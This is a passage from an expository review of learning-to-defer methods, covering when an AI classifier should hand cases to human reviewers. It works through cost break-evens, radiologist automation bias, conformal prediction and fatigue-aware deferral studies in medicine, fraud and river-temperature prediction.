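Later work tries to reduce the data each expert has to provide. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) uses a few labelled answers from each expert to predict where that expert would be right on other images. It then trains the population method on these artificial answers. If the predictions don't capture an expert's unusual weakness, the rejector won't account for it either.

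*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) instead presents a rejector that learns during use. One test used people's labels for everyday photographs, with added noise. The rejector was more accurate than a rule that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier's confidence fell below one half, and it chose more suitable experts. But each "expert" was a group of people whose labels the researchers had combined, so this test also provides little evidence about individuals.

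### Disagreement after an AI enters the hospital

In all of these tests, the radiologists gave their answers before the rejector existed. Once a hospital uses an AI every day, its radiologists may start to respond to it differently.

*AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (Sanchez, Alford and colleagues, 2023) used records from a chest X-ray aid already in clinical use. Its models predict when a clinician will disagree with the AI and how much the finding matters, and these predictions determine how the system presents the AI's answer. Clinicians disagreed with the AI 6.5% of the time on average. The researchers estimated that the system would reduce clinicians' workload by 4.8%, even if 5% of disagreements on urgent findings received a second read.

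They add that the system needs fewer false predictions of disagreement, which are a particular problem when disagreement is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of disagreements and wrongly flags 10% of the other cases. Out of 1,000 findings, it would flag 52 real disagreements and about 94 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of any extra reviews would go to findings that the clinician would have accepted.

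The rate of disagreement can also change quickly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Eight sites of an American hospital system introduced it between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year but about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

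The researchers offer two main explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' later results that the alerts were usually right, or they may have come to accept them with less scrutiny, which is called automation bias. A fall in rejections from 30 to 12 of every 100 alerts is consistent with either. If 12 alerts are false and radiologists now reject exactly those, they must have dismissed at least 18 real clots when they rejected 30, so their judgement has improved. If 30 are false and they used to reject exactly those, they now accept at least 18 false alarms.

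These explanations have opposite consequences for deferral. If radiologists have learned, their error probability e(x) has fallen and a review is worth more. If they have automation bias, their answers have moved closer to the AI's, so e(x) approaches the AI's error probability r(x). A hospital would then pay the review fee for an answer it already had. The earlier experiment, in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight, makes some learning plausible. But those radiologists had not used the AI for long, and the experiment does not show whether they would later give it too much weight.

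Follow-up scans are weak evidence. Among patients whose alert a radiologist had rejected and who had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 65% and both found one in 31%. These percentages suggest there were only about 26 such patients, and some of the clots may have formed after the first scan. Overall death rates barely changed, but radiologists rejected an alert in only 1.7% of all scans, so even a harmful change in those decisions could have too small an effect on the overall rate to detect.

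Radiologists also varied widely around the average. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost no alerts, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. The cutoff for this group had fallen from about 65% at the start to 30% in the second year before rising again. Radiologists who looked at the AI's highlighted image for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of alerts, compared with 81% for those who looked either least or most often. Skipping the AI's evidence may therefore lead to as much disagreement as examining it closely.

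A model trained on the first year's decisions would predict about 30 rejections per hundred alerts, two and a half times as many as radiologists made a year later. Retraining it on newer decisions would correct the predicted rate, but if rejections fell because of automation bias, the new model would also learn to predict agreement on alerts that a careful radiologist should reject.

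## When the reviewer may be wrong

A review can cost more than it saves even when the reviewer is usually right. The accuracy a reviewer needs depends on the fee, the AI's risk of error, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

### The break-even accuracy

Let p be the probability that a condition is present, M the cost of a miss, N the cost of a false alarm and f the review fee. Suppose the reviewer's answer is final and is right with probability a, whether or not the condition is present. There are then three options.

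| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| AI answers "no" | p × M |
| AI answers "yes" | (1 − p) × N |
| Review | f + (1 − a) × (p × M + (1 − p) × N) |

A review pays if it costs less than the cheaper of the AI's two answers. If D is the cost of that answer, the reviewer's accuracy has to exceed

a* = 1 − (D − f) / (p × M + (1 − p) × N)

The next table gives this break-even accuracy for a fee of 1 and a false alarm that costs 3.

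| Probability of the condition | Miss costs 5 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Review never pays | 100% |
| 2% | Review never pays | 80% |
| 3% | Review never pays | 68% |
| 10% | Review never pays | 87% |
| 20% | 100% | 94% |
| 30% | 86% | 97% |
| 40% | 79% | 98% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 67% | 100% | 100% |

On a graph, each column would form a V. With the costly miss, the required accuracy starts at 100% where the condition has a probability of 1%, drops steeply to 67% near 3%, and then climbs back to 100%. With the cheap miss, the line starts only at a probability of 20% and never falls below 77%. The required accuracy is lowest where the AI's two answers cost the same, and there it equals 1/2 + f(M + N)/(2MN). A reviewer less accurate than this is not worth asking about any case.

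The right-hand side of the V may be surprising because it shows that a costly miss doesn't necessarily justify more reviews. When a miss costs 100 and the condition is fairly likely, the AI can raise the alarm at an expected cost of less than 3, whereas a reviewer who wrongly cancels that alarm incurs the full cost of 100.

### Warm days on the Columbia River

Yu and colleagues studied these trade-offs with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River, in the north-western United States, is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. The model uses daily weather and river-flow records from August to November. They trained it on 1,086 days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, where it was right 92.7% of the time. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. They chose these figures for illustration and did not measure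 them.

The paper's policy uses a second model to estimate the AI's chance of error from six groups of signals, such as the AI's confidence and how far the day's data lie from the training data. The paper compares this policy with Chow's rule, which relies on the AI's probability, and with several other rejectors. In the first comparison, the simulated reviewer is always right.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
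|---|---|---|
| AI alone, alarm above a probability of 50% | None | 2.63 |
| AI alone, alarm threshold adjusted to the costs | None | 0.596 |
| Second model estimates the AI's errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Review of every day | 100% | 1.00 |

Lowering the alarm threshold removes most of the cost without any reviews. The researchers' policy saves only about 5% more, because it compares a review with the answer the AI gives at the 50% threshold, even where sounding the alarm would cost less.

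The paper also varies the cost of a miss from 1 to 500. The policy deferred 1.7% of days when a miss cost 1, and this rate rose with the cost until it levelled off at 44.0%. When a miss cost 5, reviews cost more than they saved, and the policy's total cost was 0.275 per day, against 0.268 for the AI alone. When a miss cost 10, the policy's total cost was 19.2% lower than that of the AI alone.

These figures also show which days the policy deferred. If a miss costs no more than a review, there is no reason to review a day the AI calls safe, so the first 1.7% must be days it called warm. The published costs and accuracy imply that the AI called about 42.3% of the days safe. Together these make 44.0%, the share deferred at the main setting, so the policy must have reviewed practically every day the AI called safe.

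Chow's rule reviewed about 157 fewer days and allowed at most one miss. The AI's own probabilities identified many days when warm water was very unlikely, while the second model's estimates apparently never fell below the 1% needed to skip a review. The second model ranked days by risk slightly better, but that did not help with estimates this close to zero.

However, Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made a model overconfident, its cost was 1.478 under Chow's rule and 0.566 under their own policy. Their policy beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other models. So did a simpler method that only corrected the AI's confidence, which suggests the extra signals added little.

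### A reviewer who is right 70% of the time

The researchers simulated a fallible reviewer by reversing the correct answer with a fixed probability. A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The break-even point was 93.05%, the AI's accuracy on the deferred days. This is slightly above its overall accuracy because the policy defers days on which an error would be expensive, and the AI is no more likely to be wrong on those days.

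A reviewer who is right 90% of the time makes the answers less accurate but catches most of the misses, which lowers the cost from 2.63 to about 1.04 per day (calculated from the published figures). That is still well above the 0.596 for the AI with an adjusted threshold. To match that figure, the reviewer would have to be right about 99.4% of the time under the researchers' policy, and at least 94.5% under Chow's rule.

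When the reviewer is right 70% of the time, a policy that assumes perfect reviews costs 1.994 per day. A policy that accounts for the reviewer's accuracy defers 36.8% of the days instead of 44.0%, and the cost falls to 1.563 per day. The formula shows which days are no longer deferred.

- All the days that the AI calls warm drop out, which is 1.7% of the total. Reviewing such a day would cost at least 1 + 0.3 × 51.5 = 16.45, while the false alarm it might prevent costs 3.
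- The other 5.5% are days that the AI calls safe and that have the lowest estimated risk. The risk needed to justify a review rises from 1% to about 2.7%.

The smaller group accounts for about three-quarters of the saving. Roughly 13 of its 20 or so days were warm, and the 70% reviewer would have cancelled about four correct warnings, at a cost of 100 each. The improved policy is still a poor choice because it costs more than twice as much as the AI with an adjusted threshold.

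Reviewer accuracy matters even more where the AI is unreliable. At ten other river stations, the AI was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A check for unfamiliar data flagged every day there, so the policy deferred every decision. The cost was exactly 1 per day with a perfect reviewer, but it would be about 3.6 if the reviewer were right 95% of the time and half the days were warm.

### Break-even fees with conformal prediction

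Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The version that suits rare conditions makes this guarantee separately for each class. Suppose 90% of past frauds had an estimated fraud probability of at least 0.04, and 90% of legitimate payments had a probability of at most 0.20. A new payment at 0.02 gets the single answer "legitimate" and one at 0.50 gets "fraud". A payment at 0.10 gets both answers, so the system defers it.

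*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested this on 15 public datasets, including loans, fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures. With a 90% target and a single cut-off for all cases, the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 30.5% of rare cases. Separate cut-offs raised this to 92.2%.

The guarantee limits errors within each class, so it does not make each automatic answer reliable. If there are a thousand legitimate payments for each fraud, the system may label up to a hundred of the legitimate ones "fraud" without showing them to a reviewer.

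The break-even review fee is the error cost that deferral saves per case, divided by the deferral rate. In the main tests, a miss cost 10 and a false alarm 1. Errors cost 0.143 per case under the rule with separate cut-offs, which deferred 38.3% of cases. The paper reports this cost as 0.340 in one place and 0.510 in another for the best system without deferral, so the break-even fee is either 0.51 or 0.96. The higher value fits better with the researchers' sweep, in which the break-even fee rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50.

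The paper's formula assumes a perfect reviewer, but the paper also reports that deferral saves money as long as the reviewer's error rate is below 18%. This limit depends on which cases the system defers, because an error costs 10 on a positive case and 1 on a negative case. If a fifth of the deferred cases are positive, the average error costs 2.8, and an error rate of 18% lowers the break-even fee from 0.96 to 0.46. If half are positive, the average error costs 5.5, and an error rate of about 9% lowers the fee by the same amount.

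The break-even fee can fall even faster when reviewers miss cases that the AI would catch. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) accounts for this when comparing automation with reviewing every payment. Suppose that, over 1,000 payments, the AI would approve $2,000 of fraud, block $6,000 of fraud, and cause $200 of inconvenience to honest customers. Reviewers who catch every fraud and avoid the inconvenience save $2,200, so they are worth up to $2.20 per payment. If they catch only 80% of the fraud, they still avoid the $200 of inconvenience and stop $1,600 of the fraud that the AI would approve, but they let through $1,200 that it would have blocked. They are then worth at most $0.60 per payment.

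The contents of a conformal set can also help a system choose a reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses records of which answers each expert tends to confuse. For example, if the set for an X-ray contains pneumonia and heart failure, the system could send the X-ray to a radiologist who rarely confuses the two.

### Deferring cases with too little evidence

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides which diagnoses to defer by checking whether an AI agent has collected enough evidence. The agent, a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers, questions a simulated patient and orders tests. The same model then rates the evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient", without access to the proposed diagnosis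 or the reasoning behind it. The system combines the model's probabilities for the five levels into a score, accepts the higher-scoring half of the diagnoses and defers the rest.

The agent diagnosed 84.0% of 551 acute cases correctly. It was right on 98.9% of the accepted half, and 96.6% of all its misdiagnoses went to clinicians, so it was right on only about 69% of the deferred cases. A clinician who is right 80% of the time would improve the answers in the deferred half but make them worse in the accepted half. This division is much better than the one in the river study, where the AI was as accurate on the deferred days as on the others.

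Before the system is used, its accepted diagnoses must be tested on local cases. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy must be at least 95%, which requires at least 52 accepted cases without an error. If the system fails this test, it can run each consultation five times and accept the cases where the answers agree most. If that fails too, it defers every case. In a test across nine groups of specialties, only 55% of the accepted diagnoses were right, so clinicians would have had to review every case.

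The agent can have enough evidence and still misread it. In one case, it had the ultrasound findings it needed but diagnosed gallstone pain instead of an inflamed gallbladder, and the high evidence score put the case in the accepted half. When evidence is missing, a clinician who receives the same incomplete record may do no better than the agent. When Qiu and colleagues removed the scans from the records of liver cancer patients, accuracy in the accepted half fell from 98.9% to 84.6%. Ordering the missing scan could help more than a review. Qiu and colleagues did not measure clinicians' accuracy or time, so their results cannot show whether reviews would improve accuracy enough to justify the time they take.

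Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, let language models request one more piece of evidence before diagnosing or deferring. They tested this option on 200 partly revealed records from 50 artificial patients. With one model, Qwen, the option changed the rate of wrong diagnoses by only one percentage point, but the number of correct diagnoses made without a clinician fell from 105 to 78. Qwen was also poor at recognizing when it had enough evidence, asking for more in half of the cases where it already had the complete record.

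### When the reviewer's error rate is only an estimate

Two reviewers can be equally accurate even if one makes the most costly errors far more often. Suppose a condition has a probability of 10%, a miss costs 100, a false alarm 3 and a review 1. One reviewer misses 10% of the cases with the condition and raises false alarms on 10% of the others. A second misses 55% and raises false alarms on 5%. Both are right 90% of the time, but the average cost of a review, including errors, is 2.27 with the first and 6.64 with the second. If the AI raises the alarm without a review, the average cost is 2.70, so only the first reviewer is worth asking.

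Deferral can change a reviewer's error rate. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. On conditions where the AI's prediction was usually wrong, clinicians working without AI failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. When they saw a message that the model was deferring to them on that condition, the rate was 42%. Unnecessary treatment hardly changed, at 40% and 41%. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, contrary to the instructions. A rejector that used the 31% measured without AI would underestimate how often clinicians fail to give a needed treatment after deferral.

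Reviewers can also make more mistakes when most deferred cases are of one type. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people each sorted 150 galaxy images that a rejector had deferred into two types. They were right 75% of the time when the types were equally common, but only about 65% of the time when one type made up 90% of the images. Most of the extra errors were on the common type. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts, but deferred sets can be as lopsided in practice. In the river study, about nine in ten deferred days were safe.

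Hospitals can estimate reviewers' errors from several doctors' grades, as in the retinal studies, but few of those grades will be for the rare cases with the highest costs. The river policy deferred only about 43 warm days. A miss rate of 10% measured on 43 days has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. This corresponds to 0.16 in cost per day, slightly more than the difference between Chow's rule and the researchers' policy.

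Where no measurements exist, researchers can try several values. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments, varied the share of correctly flagged errors that reviewers fix, and counted the review time used by failed corrections. When that share fell from 80% to 60%, 24 jurisdictions still met their target with a mix of AI-guided and ordinary review, but only 17 did with AI-guided review alone.

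Comparing many uncertain estimates also favours reviewers who have been lucky. Suppose the AI and the reviewer each err on 10% of cases of every kind, and a hospital has 20 past reviews for each of 50 kinds of case. By chance, the reviewer will have a perfect record on about six kinds. A rejector that treats those records as the reviewer's true accuracy will defer all six and pay the fee for no gain in accuracy.

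The hospital could instead judge the reviewer as Qiu and colleagues judge the AI, by the lower end of the confidence range for accuracy. If the reviewer has been correct in 20 out of 20 reviews, the lower end is 88%, below the AI's 90%, so the AI keeps the case. For 40 out of 40, it is 94%, and a review would be worthwhile if the fee were less than about 4% of the cost of an error.

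## Experts whose accuracy changes during a shift

A reviewer's error rate may also change between morning and evening. For the patient with the cough, deferral is worthwhile only while the doctor's error probability is below 0.05. If it rises from 0.04 in the morning to 0.06 in the afternoon, the AI should defer the same scan to her in the morning but decide itself in the afternoon. Two methods from 2026 allow for such changes. One predicts fatigue from the number of cases the expert has handled, and the other tracks the time and the expert's recent record.

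### How much experts drift

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop-based mammography study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020). Its 197 radiologists had a specificity of 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning, or about 110 more false alarms per thousand healthy women in the late morning. A gap like this is evidence of fatigue only if comparable radiologists read comparable images at both times. Lower specificity can also result from greater caution, in which case the radiologists may have missed fewer cancers.

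A second study, by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021), compared 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents (doctors still in training) with the final versions after a senior doctor's review. The two versions differed more as the day went on, but became more alike again around midday. This midday recovery was smaller towards the end of the week. Fatigue could plausibly explain this pattern, but a senior doctor may change a report's wording without changing the diagnosis.

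Mou and colleagues also looked for drift in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten kinds of object. Eighteen workers became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, and nine of them had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same photographs, so harder images do not explain the declines. But the declines affected fewer than one worker in a hundred, and chance alone would produce one or two of them if every worker were right 95% of the time throughout.

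### A fatigue curve

FALCON, a method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, developed, assumes that an expert first warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases she has handled in the session, her accuracy is

start + (peak − start) × (n / n_peak)² while n is at most n_peak

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n_mid))) after that

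Here n_peak is the workload at which the expert performs best, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example curves starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% and has a floor of 70%, with k = 0.1. In a session of 100 cases, her accuracy peaks after 5 cases, then falls to about 96% after 20, 77% after 50 and 71% after 70.

FALCON bases each decision on the current case and on n, which rises by 1 with each deferral and stays the same when the AI decides. Once the expert has passed her peak, each deferral makes her less accurate on later cases, so the cost of deferral includes that loss of accuracy.

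Suppose four cases arrive in order, an error costs 100 and there is no review fee. To keep the example short, the expert tires very quickly. She errs with probability 0.04 on the first case she handles, 0.08 on the second and 0.40 on any after that.

| Case | AI's error cost | Expert's error cost now | Added cost on later cases | Cost of deferral | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 10 | 4 | 31 | 35 | AI |
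| 2 (hard) | 40 | 4 | 26 | 30 | Expert |
| 3 (hard) | 35 | 8 | 22 | 30 | Expert |
| 4 (hard) | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 | AI |

The total cost is 52. A rejector based only on the current case would defer the first one, because 4 is less than 10. It would then defer the second and leave two hard cases to the AI, for a total of 77. Even the best plan leaves the fourth case to the AI because the expert is worse by then, although the AI is quite likely to get it wrong. The calculation has the same form as for a queue, where each deferral lengthens the wait for later cases.

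The table assumes that the rejector knows which cases are coming. FALCON instead learns what to expect by reinforcement learning. It runs through many simulated sessions and adjusts its policy π towards decisions that led to more correct answers by the end. Its objective is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to d_l < J_c(π) < d_u

where J_r is the expected number of correct answers, J_c is the expected amount of work sent to the expert, and d_l and d_u are its lower and upper bounds. To leave about 40% of cases to the AI, Zhang and colleagues set the bounds on the deferral rate at 55% and 65%. During training, the method subtracts a penalty when the rate is outside the bounds, and it raises the penalty for as long as the rate stays outside. Above the upper bound, the penalty works like a review fee that is the same for every case. Below the lower bound, it works like a bonus for deferring, so FALCON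 may have to send cases to an expert who is too tired to improve on the AI.

### What FALCON gained

The researchers tested FALCON on everyday photographs, pictures sorted by emotion, and images of colon tissue and mouse bone. Its accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best of four existing methods. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of objects. They also used CIFAR-100 to compare three patterns of fatigue.

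| Expert's accuracy during the session | Best other method, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best other method, trained on a mix of patterns | FALCON, trained on a mix of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 78.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% | 79.7% |
| Peaks, then declines gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Falls from above 90% to below 50% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 67.5% | 71.7% |

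Dividing the work between the expert and the AI was no better than using one of them alone, unless the expert tired and became less accurate.

The source of FALCON's advantage is less clear than it appears from the table. In the simulation, the expert's chance of error depends on how many cases she has handled, not on the case itself, so if she handles 60 cases in a session, her expected number of errors is the same whichever cases they are and whenever she sees them. Knowing when she is tired therefore can't reduce her errors at a fixed deferral rate. FALCON's lead at equal coverage must come mainly from leaving the AI with cases it is more likely to get right, and perhaps from keeping the number of deferrals steadier between sessions. Knowledge of fatigue is more useful for choosing the deferral rate, which the two bounds largely determine in advance.

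All the experts' answers are simulated. The tissue and bone images come with real annotators' labels, but the researchers used these only as reference labels. In one further test, the simulated expert judged colon tissue, but its accuracy followed a fatigue curve from a 1997 mammography study by Cowley and Gale, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again beat the other methods.

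FALCON also counts every case as one unit of work, however long it takes. At the German screening centres, radiologists read examinations that the software had tagged as normal much faster than the others, but FALCON would add 1 to n for either kind. Since a rejector tends to defer the harder cases, a count based on ordinary reads would probably underestimate how tired the expert is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to let the load depend on the case. A simple first step would be to add the expected reading time to n instead of 1.

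The count also never falls during a session, so a lunch break has no effect. The residents' reports suggest that breaks do help, at least early in the week.

### Following the clock and the expert's record

Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the decline. Their method, EDA-L2D, lets the expert's accuracy depend on t, the position of a case in the session. The best rule is to defer case x when

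P_t(expert is right on x) ≥ P(AI's most probable answer is right on x)

Here the general comparison has no review fee, and the expert's error probability changes over time. Time affects the decision only if the expert's accuracy crosses the AI's during the shift. If she is more accurate than the AI on a case even when she is most tired, the decision is the same throughout the shift.

The training loss is the one Mozannar and Sontag use, except that the output for "defer" now depends on t. The ideal value of this output falls as the expert becomes less accurate, so the system defers less often when she is tired.

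In the simulations, the expert's accuracy changes with time whether or not she has been working. FALCON assumes instead that only the cases she handles tire her. If her error probabilities in the four-case example were 0.04, 0.08, 0.40 and 0.40, in order, regardless of her workload, there would be no point in saving her for later. The best plan would be to defer the first two cases to her and leave the others to the AI, for a total cost of 77. The short-sighted rejector chose this plan, which was a mistake only because the expert's fatigue depended on her workload.

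Time of day alone cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth, because radiologists have usually read more cases by late morning. Comparing radiologists who have read different numbers of cases by the same hour would help separate the two effects.

EDA-L2D comes in two versions. The simpler one learns a separate "defer" output for each position in the session, in effect a schedule of when to trust the expert. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next. Its input for each new case includes whether the expert's last known answer was right.

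### Tests on three annotators, X-rays and tweets

For the first test, Mou and colleagues picked three of the CIFAR-10H workers whose accuracy changed markedly. They trained the system on simulated experts whose accuracy followed each worker's curve, shortened to 50 steps. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Worker's accuracy during the session | Rejector that ignores time | Separate output for each step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
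|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Brief lapse to about 15%, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Rise, long accurate spell, later decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Both versions deferred more images while the worker was accurate and kept more for the AI when the worker's accuracy dropped. This change was clearest for the first worker, whose accuracy fell sharply after step 30. The rejector that ignores time applied the same rule throughout.

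The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with the workers' real ones. The recurrent version beat the rejector that ignores time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain could be due to chance. This test was not fully independent of training, because the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers. The system had in effect learned when the second worker's lapse would happen, and a lapse on another day would probably come at a different time.

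For chest X-rays, the simulated expert followed the weekly pattern in the residents' reports. Mou and colleagues first scaled the pattern to between 69.5% and 88.5%, the range of individual radiologists' accuracy across five conditions in the CheXpert study. On this scale, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They describe the amplified version as a stress test.

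With the amplified drift, the method raised the average AU-ROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to about 0.837. With a second pattern, from residents in an emergency department, the average rose from 0.774 to about 0.807. Coverage fell when the expert was accurate and rose as she tired, while the rejector that ignores time deferred at a nearly constant rate. The result that led to the amplification may matter more to a hospital. If radiologists' real drift is no larger than the scaled version, a rejector that tracks it would make almost the same decisions as one that does not. Drift could still matter for scans where the costs of the two options are nearly equal, as with the patient with the cough, and where there is a fee.

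In the third test, the system had to classify tweets, presented in blocks of ten, as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither. The AI alone was right about 88% of the time. When the simulated expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. A second simulated expert improved with practice, from 65% to about 94%, which a method designed only for fatigue would model incorrectly. With this expert, the recurrent version raised the system's accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%.

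### Feedback that arrives late or never

During training, the recurrent network receives feedback after every case on whether the expert was right. In use, it can receive this feedback only for cases it deferred, and only once someone has checked the answer. Until then, it keeps the last result it received.

Suppose a radiologist errs on 5% of cases when fresh and 20% when tired, and is equally likely to be either. A single wrong answer raises the probability that she is tired to 80%, and it then takes nine correct answers in a row to bring that probability back below 50%. If the rejector stops deferring to her after the mistake, it receives no more answers that could show she was fresh all along or has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check, but leave this to future work.

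A wrong answer may also depend more on the difficulty of the case than on the expert. If a rejector defers the hardest scans, its radiologist will make more mistakes than she does on ordinary ones, and the rejector could misclassify this as fatigue. The simulated experts were equally accurate on easy and hard cases, so only the small replay of real answers tested for this problem.

The experiments suggest that feedback matters less than the timetable. In the first test, withholding feedback reduced the gain of about 3.3 percentage points by at most 0.36. For the first worker, providing results only every ten cases reduced the benefit of feedback from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random reduced it only to 0.27. Delay did more harm because the expert's accuracy had changed by the time the results arrived, whereas occasional false results partly average out.

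This helps in medicine, where biopsy results take days and some missed cancers appear years later. A hospital could rarely give the rejector same-day feedback, but it might still use past records to find out when its radiologists make more mistakes.

A system that has learned when a worker's accuracy usually changes does less well when the worker departs from that pattern. The researchers lowered each worker's accuracy by 15 percentage points for five consecutive steps, a dip that the system had not seen in training. During these dips, the recurrent version's advantage over the rejector that ignores time shrank from 2.2 to 0.7 points for the second worker and from 0.9 to 0.2 for the third. Feedback contributed 0.2 to 0.6 points during the dips, which was more than usual but not enough to make up the loss. The recurrent version was 1.6 points worse than the rejector that ignores time when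 a session ran ten steps longer than in training and the third worker was also 10 points less accurate than at the end of the usual session.

Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could also use a minute-by-minute record of an expert's mistakes to monitor that expert. They recommend using such records only for deferral decisions.

### Experts who come and go

Some methods learn entirely during use and occasionally try out other options, which EDA-L2D does not do. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, the experts' skill and availability can both change from case to case. The system usually chooses the available option with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks one at random so that it keeps learning about options it would otherwise ignore. It receives feedback only on whether the chosen option was right and what that option cost.

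The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the total extra cost over T cases, compared with the best fixed rule of the same type, grows no faster than T to the power of two-thirds. The bound on the average extra cost per case therefore halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold.

One test used 100,000 news articles on four topics. Each of three simulated experts knew two topics and guessed on the others, and the topics they knew changed during the run. The system still sent most articles to experts who could classify them. But its exploration schedule implies about 6,100 random choices, and in more than half of these the system would assign a random topic label instead of picking a random expert. In a hospital, that would mean giving some patients random diagnoses. A safer version would explore only by requesting reviews that the rejector would otherwise skip, which would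 add fees but wouldn't put patients at risk in the same way.

*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses past data instead of random trials. The system predicts temperatures and can pay for a forecast from one of four experts, which are other statistical models. It first learns how the experts' errors are correlated from an archive in which all four made forecasts for the same dates. In use, it sees only the chosen expert's forecast, but uses it to update its estimates of the others, including any that are absent. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, seeing one reduces the variance of the system's prediction of the other by 64%. On data from Jena in Germany, keeping this estimate when an expert returned after an absence, instead of starting afresh, lowered the average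 cost only slightly, from 2.915 to 2.906.

Montreuil and colleagues also varied the fee on the Jena data. The cost of each forecast was its squared error, on a transformed temperature scale, plus any fee.

| Fee per consultation | Share of forecasts bought from an expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 60.6% |
| 6.4 | 0% |

A fee of 0.8 prevented about 710 consultations over the 1,800 test forecasts. The system had the lowest cost at every fee tested below 6.4. At 6.4 it used only its own forecasts and tied with the best of the other methods. The image classifiers' coverage changed in sudden jumps, but this system had an intermediate consultation rate at 0.8, probably because the value of a consultation varies widely between forecasts.

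The method that corrects an expert's answer before using it shows a similar decline in purchases as the fee rises. Montreuil and colleagues, also using weather data from Jena, raised the fee 50-fold from about 0.17, and the share of forecasts bought fell from 96% to 0.1%. They retuned the system at each fee, so a hospital that changed its fee without retuning might see a different result.

In both weather studies, the experts are mostly forecasting models, which do not tire, and the true temperature is known before the next decision. Radiologists' errors may also be correlated, for example if a new scanner produces images that all of them find hard to read. One radiologist's mistakes would then be a reason to trust the others less on those images, but the hospital would learn of the mistakes only when the patients' diagnoses were confirmed.
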